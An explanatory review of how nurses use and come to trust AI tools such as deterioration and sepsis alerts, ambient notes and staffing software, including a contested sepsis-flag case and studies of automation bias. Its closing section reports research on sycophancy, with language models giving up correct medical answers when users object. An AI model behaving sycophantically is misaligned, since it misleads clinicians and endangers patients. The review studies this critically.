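# Trust, Overtrust and Moral Disengagement in AI-Supported Nursing

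## What do nurses use AI for, and what is their part in the decision?

Many hospital nurses now work with artificial intelligence (AI) every day. Software estimates which patients may soon get worse, drafts nurses' notes, calculates how many nurses a ward needs and phones patients at home before surgery. An AI system here means software that learns patterns from data and produces predictions, recommendations or text. Hospitals also use much older scoring charts, such as the Modified Early Warning Score, which assigns points for abnormal vital signs. This chart does not count as AI because experts set the points in advance and it does not learn from data.

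Wells and Park (2026) made the same distinction in *AI Comes for Nursing*, where they used focus groups and industry and news sources to list the AI tools that nurses encounter. They wrote it for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. It opens with an invented nurse, Susan, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., on a night based on several real nurses' experiences. A composite is weak evidence about the average night, and surveys give only a rough idea of scale. *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, published by Wolters Kluwer, which sells software to clinicians, reports that 44% of nurses use generative AI (the kind that writes) daily in 2026 and 18% never use it. Those figures probably largely reflect chatbots and other tools that nurses open on purpose, but much of the AI in a hospital reaches nurses without their asking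 for it.

### Alerts and triage

An early warning system estimates the risk that a patient will soon deteriorate. It is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians alerts, scores or recommendations about a particular patient. One early warning system is the Epic Deterioration Index, part of the electronic health record that Epic sells to hospitals. According to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*, the index combines vital signs, laboratory results, age and nurses' assessments, and recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

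The output is a number, and each hospital decides what response it triggers. RWJBarnabas, a New Jersey hospital group, marks scores up to 30 green, 31 to 59 yellow and 60 or more red, according to *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* in Becker's Hospital Review. Its leaders chose to alert the rapid response team, the critical care staff who come to a ward when a patient is in trouble, rather than the bedside nurse, who supplies part of the input. Among 23,132 high-risk patients, deaths fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the group introduced the system. The researchers credit staff education and the automatic notifications along with the score, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects.

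Other hospitals route the alert differently. At UCHealth in Colorado, a critical care nurse in a remote centre watches the patients the software flags and alerts the nurse on the ward, according to UCHealth's *Artificial intelligence and human skill combine to help patients avoid ICU* (2022). *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* evaluated alerts that prompted nurses and physicians on four wards to follow a joint routine.

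Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has its own alerts because early treatment matters so much. At St. Luke's University Health Network in Pennsylvania, the alert goes to both the nurse and the treating clinician, who are expected to examine the patient (*Leading the Way in Sepsis Prevention*, 2026). The hospital chain HCA sends its alert, SPOT, to the care team's mobile devices. Staff then assess the patient and begin treatment if they confirm sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

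The clearest case of an alert addressed to nurses comes from two emergency departments at UC San Diego, where Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied a model called COMPOSER. The nurse sees a risk score together with the patient data that contributed most to it, and picks from a standard set of responses. Nurses dismissed only 5.9% of the alerts over five months. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, a commentary on the study, treats that as a sign of remarkable buy-in. It may be. But nurses who accepted alerts without much thought would produce the same low figure, and a dismissal rate cannot tell the two apart. *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, about a Korean alert for hospital wards, describes how clinicians interpret and respond to such warnings as crucial and understudied.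 (How accurate the alerts are is a separate matter, and a contested one.)

Triage aids rank patients by urgency, and the nurse decides whom to see first. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) includes a description of one such tool by Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise. The tool compares what the triage nurse has typed with the patient's vital signs and old record. A single episode of vomiting, a slightly fast heart rate and a borderline fever might each look minor, but they mean more if the record shows an earlier wound infection that the patient forgot to mention.

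Similar software screens text for nurses who work by telephone. *Natural Language Processing in Nursing Practice for Clinical Reasoning and Workflow* (Iwase, Teshima and colleagues, 2026) reviews a system that searches outpatient appointment and triage notes for safety concerns. When it finds a high-risk one, a nurse calls the patient at once. The system cut the cases needing manual review from 4,215 a month to 705. Staff no longer check the other 3,500 or so by hand, so if the software misses a concern in one of them, manual review can't catch it.

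### Notes, rosters, sensors and telephone calls

In ambient documentation, a microphone picks up the conversation in the room, software drafts the clinical note, and the clinician corrects it. The software uses a large language model, an AI system that is trained on text and can write, summarise and converse. Goettl told Hagland that hospitals are now putting these microphones in patients' rooms, and that nurses will have to learn to say aloud what they are doing, which is new to many of them. On a children's ward, the software must also distinguish the patient from the family.

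Some AI tools summarize patient charts. *Oracle targets nurses with latest AI tool* (Hughes, 2026) reports that since September 2026, US nurses have been able to search charts by voice and generate nursing summaries with an Oracle product that physicians got two years earlier. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* credits a generative AI tool at Mercy Health with cutting the time for end-of-shift notes by 83%, but McKinsey is a consultancy that argues for redesigning nursing work in this way.

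A summary has to match the spoken handover. In Hwang's *Risky Business* (2024), an article in a nurses' union magazine, the outgoing nurse passes on which laboratory values to watch and which medicine is running two hours late because the pharmacy got the order wrong. Iwase and colleagues found only six studies that tested language software in real nursing practice, and their search was not designed to capture the newest models. In one of the six, from a neonatal intensive care unit in 2012, clinicians found 90% of the automatic handover summaries easy to understand and 70% accurate. That system is old, but someone still has to check the summaries because one can be easy to understand and still be inaccurate. In Wells and Park's composite account, the nurse spends part of the night looking for errors in AI summaries and AI-generated orders.

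Nurses hardly use staffing software themselves. The program calculates how many nurses a shift needs, or which ones, and nurses are expected to follow the schedule. Nurses told the magazine of National Nurses United (2024), the largest US union of registered nurses, that their hospital had reduced the hours of resource nurses, the spare staff who help where needed, because a program called Clairvia did not show enough demand. Susan, the composite nurse, asked not to work a shift but works it because she found nobody who could override the scheduling system. *HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026) reports that HCA nurses have made a similar complaint about a tool called Timpani.

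Remote monitoring systems use sensors or cameras to alert nurses, who then have to go and check the patient. UC Davis Health in California tried a chest sensor, the BioButton, that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing on a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, said in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* that the alerts showed something had changed but not what. The hospital stopped using the device after about a year because it saw no clear advantage over its existing monitors. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, a central team sends alerts to the wards, and policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse, estimates that about half are false. Kaiser says it tests the systems rigorously and leaves decisions with care teams. Emory, in Atlanta, extended its AI fall alerts to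 five hospitals after a pilot with fewer falls, according to Health Data Management's *Emory expanded AI fall alerts to five hospitals* (2026).

AI telephone agents talk to patients directly. *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (Perrone, 2025) describes an assistant from the company Qventus at a Little Rock hospital. It identifies itself as AI at the start of each call, collects records before surgery and summarises them for staff. Mount Sinai in New York uses an agent named Sofiya to instruct patients before a heart procedure. The unit's director told Scientific American that Sofiya had saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. Denash Forbes, a nurse at Mount Sinai for 37 years, testified to the City Council that nurses still have to check its work.

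Some nurses like these tools. A nurse manager at UC San Diego Health told the University of California that on-screen prompts keep her organised. But nurses often have to verify what the software produces. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* cites the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a patient-safety organisation, which calls relying on clinicians alone to double-check AI "an unreliable safety strategy".

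### The nurse's position

Nurses are well placed to check AI output in one respect. They spend hours with the patient, while physicians come and go, and they notice things that never reach the record. Beebe mentions the look and feel of a patient's skin. Ziad Obermeyer, a Berkeley professor who studies medical algorithms, told Scientific American that models mostly analyse electronic records, which often don't include how a patient walks or answers a question.

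In other respects the position is weak. Physicians order most treatment and nurses carry it out. Protocols, which are standing instructions for common emergencies, tell nurses to begin certain steps as soon as a patient meets set criteria. A charge nurse runs the shift and can direct the others. Yet each registered nurse also holds a personal licence and has to answer for what he or she does under it, whoever gave the instruction. (Who is liable in law when an AI system had a part in the harm is a further question.)

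Fernandes, Shinners and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, note that professional regulations around the world now give nurses more responsibility and autonomy. They define nursing decision-making as the process of analysing, interpreting and acting on clinical information. On a ward, a nurse may interpret the information correctly but lack the authority to act on it.

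In a National Nurses United survey, 40% of nurses at facilities with automated predictions of outcomes and complications said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). The union was calling for an immediate pause on AI in health care, so the figure may not hold for nurses in general. Perrone reports that the union has also pressed for nurses to be protected from discipline if they disregard automated advice.

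### Adam Hart and the sepsis flag

Adam Hart, who has been a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, gave the fullest account of his case to Scientific American. A few years ago, he was helping in the emergency department and listening to the ambulance report on a newly arrived elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag came up in the hospital's electronic system.

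The charge nurse followed the protocol for the flag and told Hart to put the woman in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing. He warned that her body could not clear a large volume of fluid quickly and that the excess could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who had overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume.

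This is Hart's account. A hospital spokesperson would not comment on the specific case, but said that AI "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams". In Perrone's earlier account, which does not mention dopamine, the physician's intervention led to a slow infusion of fluids. *Incident 1374* in the AI Incident Database (2026) lists the developer of the alert as unknown and gives no date for the event. Both press accounts agree that the flag led to an order for rapid fluids, that the bedside nurse objected on clinical grounds, and that the objection failed until a physician took it up.

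Neither account reports whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the flag was right but the order was still dangerous, and a more accurate alert would not have helped her. The software had only estimated a risk, and the protocol turned that estimate into an order for a large dose of fluid. The pressure on Hart came from a written rule and a colleague with the authority to enforce it, whatever he thought of the software. A paper score could have set off the same sequence. According to Hart, the situation was saved partly by luck, because the physician happened to be within earshot.

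Four terms help distinguish such cases. Trust is a nurse's willingness to depend on a system without being certain that it is right. Reliance is acting on the system's output, whether or not the nurse trusts it. Overtrust is more trust than the system's reliability warrants. Moral disengagement is the set of mental processes that let people act against their own standards without blaming themselves.

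Hart neither trusted the alert nor relied on it. If he had given the fluids against his own assessment, he would have relied on it without trusting it. If he had then told himself that the protocol had made the decision and he had only carried it out, he would have been moving towards moral disengagement. The alert helped at first because it got a very sick woman seen quickly. A few minutes later, the charge nurse was using it to overrule an examination Hart had already done, which raises the question of when support for a nurse's judgement becomes a substitute for it.

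## How do nurses come to trust an AI system?

Most nurses check an AI system's alerts to some extent, and how much they check depends partly on how far they trust the system. Rechecking every alert from scratch would leave them little benefit from the software, but without any checks they would only be passing its output along. The main theories of this kind of trust come from research on autopilots, ships' navigation and factory controls, so applying them to a hospital ward involves some guesswork.

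### What trust rests on

The standard account is *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent," whether a person or a machine, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. In its model, a person's beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if nothing gets in the way. On a ward, many other things affect what a nurse does. She may trust a risk score but not open it because two other patients need her, or distrust it but act on it because hospital policy requires it.

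Lee and See name three grounds for trust. Performance is what the system does, including how often it has been right and how predictable it is. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why someone built the system and whether people are using it for that. A nurse might trust a sepsis alert because it caught two cases last month (performance), because she knows which vital signs and laboratory values it uses (process), or because she believes the hospital bought it only to find sepsis early (purpose).

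Process is the hardest of these to understand when software has learned its own patterns from data. The COMPOSER sepsis alert in San Diego shows nurses the patient data that contributed most to a score, which helps somewhat but falls well short of an explanation. Without one, people tend to assume that a system's method is sound if it performs well. That assumption can fail with a patient unlike those in the data the system learned from.

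According to Lee and See, trust tends to be stable when it rests on several grounds but can collapse quickly when it rests on only one. A nurse who knows only that the alert has usually been right has no other reason to trust it after a week of frequent errors.

Lee and See also argue that people don't form trust mainly by weighing evidence. People rely on category and reputation, for example when they trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and rules behind the title. They also rely on feeling, which in Lee and See's model influences reasoning more than reasoning influences it. Lee and See give the example of a boiler operator who used to judge the furnace by its sounds, its smells and the colour of the fire, and who felt uneasy when computers separated him from those cues. Nurses who judge a patient partly by the look and feel of the skin may recognise his unease.

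Two nurses on the same ward can differ greatly in how much they trust the same alert. Hoff and Bashir's 2015 review, also called *Trust in automation*, covered 127 experiments published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted this variation into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. Zhang and colleagues, summarising the model for a study of automated vehicles, link it to culture, age and gender. Situational trust varies with the circumstances, such as how busy the shift is. Learned trust comes from experience of the system itself and of similar ones.

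Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See cite an experiment with automation whose reliability stayed constant, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but present this as a guess that needs testing.

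### From the first briefing to months of use

Nurses can form an opinion of an AI system, such as an alert for deteriorating patients, before they have seen it work. Tan, Chan and Taye (2026), in *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots*, interviewed 16 young nurses at a Singapore hospital where robots had appeared only in demonstrations and small pilots. The nurses had formed fairly detailed expectations from briefings, videos and talk among colleagues. They hoped for less physical and routine work, and worried about safety and the loss of human touch. A robot that carries supplies is very different from an alert that scores a patient's risk, but nurses probably form expectations of both in similar ways.

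A nurse who gets a good briefing may trust an alert's purpose from the start. People might expect faith to come last, after a person has seen that something works and then understood it. But in an experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of faith in it, before they had much experience of its performance. Many nurses get no such introduction. In the *2026 State of Nursing Report* (2026) from the recruitment company Incredible Health, one nurse in five said that AI tools "just appear" with no plan or explanation, and nearly half had received no training.

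Suppose that one in five of the system's alerts is genuine and that a nurse sees ten alerts in her first month. If the alerts are independent of one another, about one nurse in nine will see ten false alarms in a row (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), and about one in thirty will see five or more genuine alerts. Two such nurses could work on the same ward with the same software, and one would think it useless while the other thought it remarkable. Neither would have reasoned badly, because a month of alerts feels like enough experience to judge by, but ten alerts are too few.

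Errors may also affect a nurse's trust more than successes do. One reason is emotional: a success confirms what she expected and passes unnoticed, while an error violates the expectation, and in Lee and See's account such violations trigger the feelings that change trust. Another reason, inferred from how wards work, is that she rarely sees a success clearly. When an alert is right, she has often noticed the problem already, so she gives the software little credit. If she hasn't noticed it, the team treats the patient early and the patient may never get worse, which looks the same to her as a false alarm.

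False alarms and misses probably affect a nurse's trust in different ways. After many false alarms, she answers the next alert more slowly. After a miss, in which a patient collapses with no warning, she may still answer alerts as fast as ever but stop assuming that patients are well when the software is silent. Misses are rarer than false alarms but much more memorable, and she has no comparable memory of the thousands of hours when the software was correctly silent.

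Colleagues can change her opinion without any change in the software. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted the effect. The same thing could presumably happen in reverse in a break room. It also matters whether the nurse knows who is behind a message. In Wells and Park's composite account of a night shift, a virtual nurse sends Susan to a patient at risk of falling, and Susan never learns the virtual nurse's name or location. She has no reputation to go by. (The wording and manner of a message affect trust as well.)

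After some months of this, the nurse's trust should become more specific. She may learn that the alert works well for pneumonia but poorly for patients just back from surgery, and check it accordingly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Role reconstruction and competency requirements of emergency nurses*, interviewed 22 nurses in two Shanghai emergency departments who had used AI triage, monitoring and similar tools every day for between six months and three years. The nurses valued the tools for cutting repetitive work and identifying very sick patients earlier, but were still cautious about their reliability and safety. So daily use doesn't necessarily remove caution. But the study recorded each nurse's views at only one time, so it can't show whether that caution had grown or shrunk since the first month.

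The sequence above is pieced together from theory, laboratory work and one-off interviews. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus (2019) called research on how people adjust their trust to a system's real performance "rather scarce". A study that followed the same nurses from their first briefing through a year of receiving alerts would be more useful than several more surveys.

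### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would object to the phrase "trust an AI system". In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Her example was the neighbours of the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who could tell the time by his regular habits. If he slept in one day, they might be disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had relied on his habits and not on his goodwill towards them. For other philosophers, trust depends on answerability instead of goodwill, so a trusted person who fails owes an explanation. A sepsis model has no goodwill and can't owe anyone an explanation, so on either account a nurse can only rely on it, as she relies on a thermometer.

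C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022) defends a less demanding notion of trust, in which trusting something means no longer questioning it. A climber, for example, trusts a rope by putting its strength out of mind and getting on with the climb. People can also trust phones, their own memory and one another in this way.

The two sides largely agree on the facts about software but disagree about what the word "trust" is for. Baier's side wants to use it for a relationship in which betrayal is possible, and can fairly say that a nurse who feels betrayed by an alert is blaming the wrong thing, since somebody chose the alert and set its threshold. Nguyen's side can reply that nurses do stop questioning their instruments, that they have to do so to get through a shift, and that this attitude has consequences whether or not an instrument can be held responsible.

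Lee and See take a middle position. They accept that automation has no intentions, and they call this a fundamental problem for applying theories of trust between people to machines, because loyalty and benevolence are central to that trust. But they add that designers build their own intentions into what they make, and that people tend to attribute motives to machines that talk.

On the strict view, the question of trust is about people. A nurse should ask how reliable the alert is for patients like hers, and then whether she trusts whoever gave her the answer, such as the vendor, the hospital's safety committee or the colleague who tested it. The thin view treats trust in the tool as a real state of mind that can be too high or too low and that training might correct. This view is awkward for nurses, who are taught to verify, because a nurse who checks every output does not yet trust the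 system in Nguyen's sense, and once she does, she has stopped checking. Defining trust as a willingness to depend on a system is also a thin view, but it allows for a nurse who depends on an alert and still looks at the patient.

Some intensive care nurses in Istanbul came close to the strict view. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) quote one who said that nurses would be at fault if they harmed a patient by following a recommendation without questioning it: "We cannot blame AI." Another argued that AI should not make such decisions because it would bear no responsibility for them.

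An older experiment, described by Lee and See, suggests the same thing. People running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller did the work in both cases. Trust was a stronger predictor of whether people handed over control when they thought they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that they felt ultimately responsible for whatever a machine did, but felt they shared responsibility with a human partner. If nurses feel the same, relying on AI would not by itself make a decision seem less their own. However, the finding may not carry over to nurses, who work with charge nurses and protocols that the simulated plant did not have.

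### What nurses say about trust

Most recent studies of nurses' trust in AI survey each nurse only once. Such a survey can show that two opinions are correlated, but not which came first or what nurses do when the AI's score doesn't match the patient's condition.

The most careful of these studies is *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention to use AI triage* by Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), who invited all 196 eligible triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals piloting the same system and analysed 162 replies. Every nurse had used the system for at least three months. It uses the patient's vital signs and main complaint to recommend one of four urgency levels, which the nurse can accept or override.

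A favourable attitude to the system was most strongly associated with how well it fitted the work of triage (a standardised coefficient of 0.48), followed by psychological safety (0.40) and how understandable its reasons seemed (0.39). A coefficient of 0.48 means that a nurse who rated the fit one standard deviation higher would, with the other ratings equal, have an attitude about half a standard deviation more favourable. Nurses with a more favourable attitude also had a stronger intention to keep using the system (0.63). This link seemed slightly weaker among nurses who saw more risk in using it, but the confidence interval for that effect included zero.

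Psychological safety usually means a team's shared belief that members can question things and admit error without punishment. Jiang and colleagues narrowed it to a nurse's own sense that she could use, question, override or report the AI without blame. Nurses who felt free to disagree with the system also liked it better, which hospitals that want nurses to accept AI might take as a reason to protect overrides. But causation could run the other way, since nurses who are happy with the system have had fewer occasions to override it and find out what happens. The study also measured only attitude and intention, and did not measure trust or record triage decisions.

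Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, measured trust among 550 nurses at five hospitals in the Chinese cities of Jinan and Hangzhou and found an average of 2.61 out of 5. They conclude that uncertainty about AI lowers trust, that trust raises "AI competence", and that hospitals should therefore build trust. But the sample question for "AI competence" is about whether AI produces accurate output, not about the nurses' skill. The strong correlation between trust and competence (0.77) therefore shows little more than that nurses who think AI is accurate trust it.

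The finding about uncertainty is even less reliable. The paper reports a correlation of −0.31 between uncertainty and trust, but its regression gives a positive coefficient of 0.39. Both can't be right, and the correlation is probably the wrong one. If uncertainty and trust correlate at −0.31 and trust and competence at 0.77, then uncertainty and competence can correlate at no more than about 0.37, but the paper reports 0.43. If the first correlation is +0.31 instead, all the figures are consistent, including the reported 63% of variation in competence explained. On these numbers, nurses who felt more uncertain about AI trusted it more. That would be a strange result, and it may only mean that some nurses agreed with every statement on the form or that someone scored a scale backwards. Either way, the study doesn't support the claim that reducing uncertainty raises trust.

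Another problem with the trust scale is the item "I would rely on AI without hesitation." A nurse who strongly agrees is arguably a worry, but the study counts her answer as a good sign. Liu and colleagues also define trust to include a belief in the system's benevolence, which Baier's side says software can't have.

Interviews give a better idea of how nurses reason. Sengul and colleagues held seven online focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses at two Istanbul hospitals between April and June 2026, using five scenarios, including one with a persuasive but misleading AI recommendation. The nurses would accept a recommendation as a prompt, then check it against the monitor and then against the patient. One said, "I never apply something that I have not seen directly myself." Another pointed out that nurses question even doctors' orders, so they could hardly follow a machine without checking.

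In the focus groups, the nurses described what they would do in front of colleagues, in a profession that takes pride in checking. About 82% of them rarely used AI for problems in intensive care, and another 11% never did. A focus group can't establish whether they would still check an AI system's recommendations after hundreds of good ones.

*Nurses' Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice*, a systematic review by Scott, Zhao and colleagues published in June 2026, covers 20 studies. It includes only nurses who had used AI tools, which guards against reports of imagined experience. Nurses spoke well of AI when it fitted nursing tasks, gave output they could interpret, and came with training and working equipment. They complained of poor integration with records, privacy problems and output that ignored the patient's context. The literature search ended in September 2023, so the review barely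 covers newer language tools. The reviewers sorted the findings mainly by the categories of an established technology acceptance model. They acknowledge that this model may give too little weight to professional judgement and accountability, so the review is likely to contain more about usefulness than about responsibility.

One experiment suggests that nurses can like an AI system's explanations without becoming more likely to follow its advice. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) had nurses and shift planners try a prototype that forecast staffing needs and suggested changes to the roster. Participants liked the explanations, but these made no significant difference to how often they accepted the suggestions or how confident they felt. Many also misread the display of how uncertain the forecasts were. The study involved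 scheduling rather than patient care, and a rule-based program produced the suggestions, so the results may not apply to clinical AI. They still suggest a limit to the link that Jiang and colleagues found between clear reasons and a favourable attitude, since a better opinion of a tool may not change how people use it.

Many nurses seem to use AI without trusting it much. EMARKETER's *Nurses' AI use surges, but training and time-savings lag as skepticism remains* reports that 83% of nurses who use AI say its answers are rarely or only sometimes accurate enough to use without double-checking. Nurses who keep using tools they feel they must check are relying on them in a limited way, which a question about trust alone would not measure. McKinsey found the opposite pattern in a survey of more than 500 US nurses, whose strong belief in AI's potential had not led them to use it widely.

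### Trust in the employer

A nurse can believe an algorithm is accurate and still distrust the hospital that installed it. For example, software that predicts how many nurses a ward needs might be right on average, but management might use it to staff every shift at the minimum. Evidence of accuracy won't remove her distrust, because she doubts the hospital's purpose in using the software.

The best-known figure on nurses' trust in AI is about their trust in employers, although people often cite it as though it were about AI. National Nurses United surveyed nurses from 18 January to 4 March 2024, and 60% disagreed that they trusted their employer to introduce AI "with patient safety as the first priority." A nurse could disagree with that and still trust the AI tools on her ward. Michelle Mahon, a nurse on the union's staff, attributed the distrust to the pandemic, which she said "destroyed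 nurses' trust in our employers."

The union received just over 2,300 responses from its own members, according to its magazine, *National Nurse* (April-May-June 2024). That is about 1% of the nearly 225,000 nurses it represented a few months earlier (Castillo, 2023, *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*). Nurses with a grievance may well have been more likely to reply. The 60% is good evidence that many unionised nurses distrusted their employers on this point in early 2024, but it can't establish the proportion among all American nurses, then or now.

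In the same survey, half of the respondents said their employer used software to work out how sick patients were and how many hours of nursing they would need. Of those, 69% said its results did not match their own assessments. These nurses would find it hard to separate doubts about the tool from doubts about the employer, because a score that understates how sick patients are also justifies a smaller staff.

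Later surveys have not repeated the union's question, so it is unclear whether trust in employers has changed since. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust* reports on trust in the tools instead, finding that in 2026 only 22% of nurses trusted them to support safe care and 39% were unsure. In the same survey, 19% believed nurses had a real say in choosing the tools. In Incredible Health's 2026 survey of 2,240 US nurses, 8% thought their employer had communicated a clear AI strategy for their role, and only 17% thought so where AI was already in use.

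When nurses aren't told what an AI system is for, they have to work it out themselves, and some have concluded that it is there to watch them. The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), published shortly before contract negotiations, reports that call-centre nurses said monitoring tools and AI put speed and savings ahead of safety. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace 'surveillance'* carries both sides, including the Michigan Health & Hospital Association, which rejects the charge of surveillance and says its members use AI mainly to improve patients' outcomes. In *A.I.'s impact on nursing and health care*, National Nurses United also fears that hospitals and software companies will refuse liability for a model's mistake and leave it with the nurse, whose licence is at stake.

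Lee and See point out that people trust a supervisor based on ability, integrity and goodwill, but trust an organisation based on whether it supports them and treats them fairly. A nurse may therefore trust the manager who introduces an alert but doubt the company that owns the hospital. Trust suffers especially when managers' actions contradict their stated intentions, so a hospital that promises nurses AI will free their time and then cuts staff will probably lose their trust.

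Nurses who help choose AI tools tend to trust and use them more, according to Incredible Health. Taking part may give them a reason to believe in the tool's purpose, or at least a chance to see how it works before it reaches their patients. Or hospitals may mostly invite nurses who already like the technology.

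## How do a system's language and manner affect trust?

Nurses also judge an AI system by how it presents its output. A colleague who speaks fluently about a patient usually knows the case, because people who don't know it tend to hesitate or get details wrong. Fluency is not a reliable cue with a large language model, which can write equally smooth sentences about a correct blood result and a wrong one. For alerts and scores, presentation includes colours, numbers and wording. Most experiments on how presentation affects trust involve doctors or members of the public, so applying their findings to nurses takes some inference.

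### Fluency and confidence

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats it as plausible that confident wording makes clinicians more willing to accept wrong advice, but reports no study that tested this directly.

A randomised trial from 2025 comes fairly close to addressing this question. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in each group chose to consult them, according to NEJM Clinician.

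Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which advice the physician had seen. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). First-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

No nurses took part in the trial. Its averages include the three cases in which both groups saw correct advice, so if the errors did harm only in the cases where they occurred, the loss in those cases was about twice the average loss. Some of that loss may not be due to automation bias, the tendency to follow wrong automated advice or to miss what the automation did not flag. A physician who rejected the bad advice and reasoned alone would still tend to score lower than one who had the right answer on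 the screen, and no group worked without ChatGPT for comparison. Both groups read the same kind of prose, so the trial can't show how much of the effect came from ChatGPT's manner.

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 members of the public 15 chatbot replies about problems such as chest pain and rashes, some worded confidently and some tentatively. Tone made little difference, partly because participants tended to think the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased the answer. Accuracy mattered much more, although 36% of participants accepted a wrong answer about a headache with disturbed vision. The study is weak evidence that tone is harmless, because the researchers did not vary tone independently of accuracy and showed everyone the replies in the same order.

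### Scores and stated uncertainty

Colour coding can make a risk score look more certain than it is. At RWJBarnabas, a patient who scores 59 is yellow and one who scores 60 is red, though their risks are presumably almost the same. A nurse who sees only the colour can't tell that the second patient only just reached the red threshold.

People also defer to short outputs that make no written argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on a standard scale. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very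 experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Telling users how likely the advice is to be right can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which one helped.

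The rating in that trial averaged ratings from three different language models. It was not based on phrases such as "I'm not certain" in ChatGPT's own answers, which may or may not be more common when it is wrong. GP trainees in Germany, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, said that language models could sound very certain and reveal their limits only when someone challenged them. Even an honest estimate is not enough if the reader misunderstands it. Many of the nurses and planners misunderstood the staffing forecasts that Rollwagen and colleagues showed them.

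### Agreement with the user

Language models tend to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. One cause is training, which often rewards the answers people prefer, and people tend to prefer agreement. If a nurse who suspects a urinary infection asks a model whether the patient's confusion fits one, a yes may seem like a second opinion even if the model is only agreeing with her.

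In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models give in to false medical claims. They put 500 medical questions to five openly available models in 1.2 million trials. When the user's first question contained the false claim, the models endorsed it 2.5% of the time. When a model had first answered correctly and the user then objected with the same claim, the model gave up its correct answer 7.0% of the time.

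The researchers also varied who the user claimed to be. The models gave in to 5.1% of mistaken objections from laypeople, 5.8% from nurses and 9.0% from physicians. Giving the models the verified answer in advance lowered the overall rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

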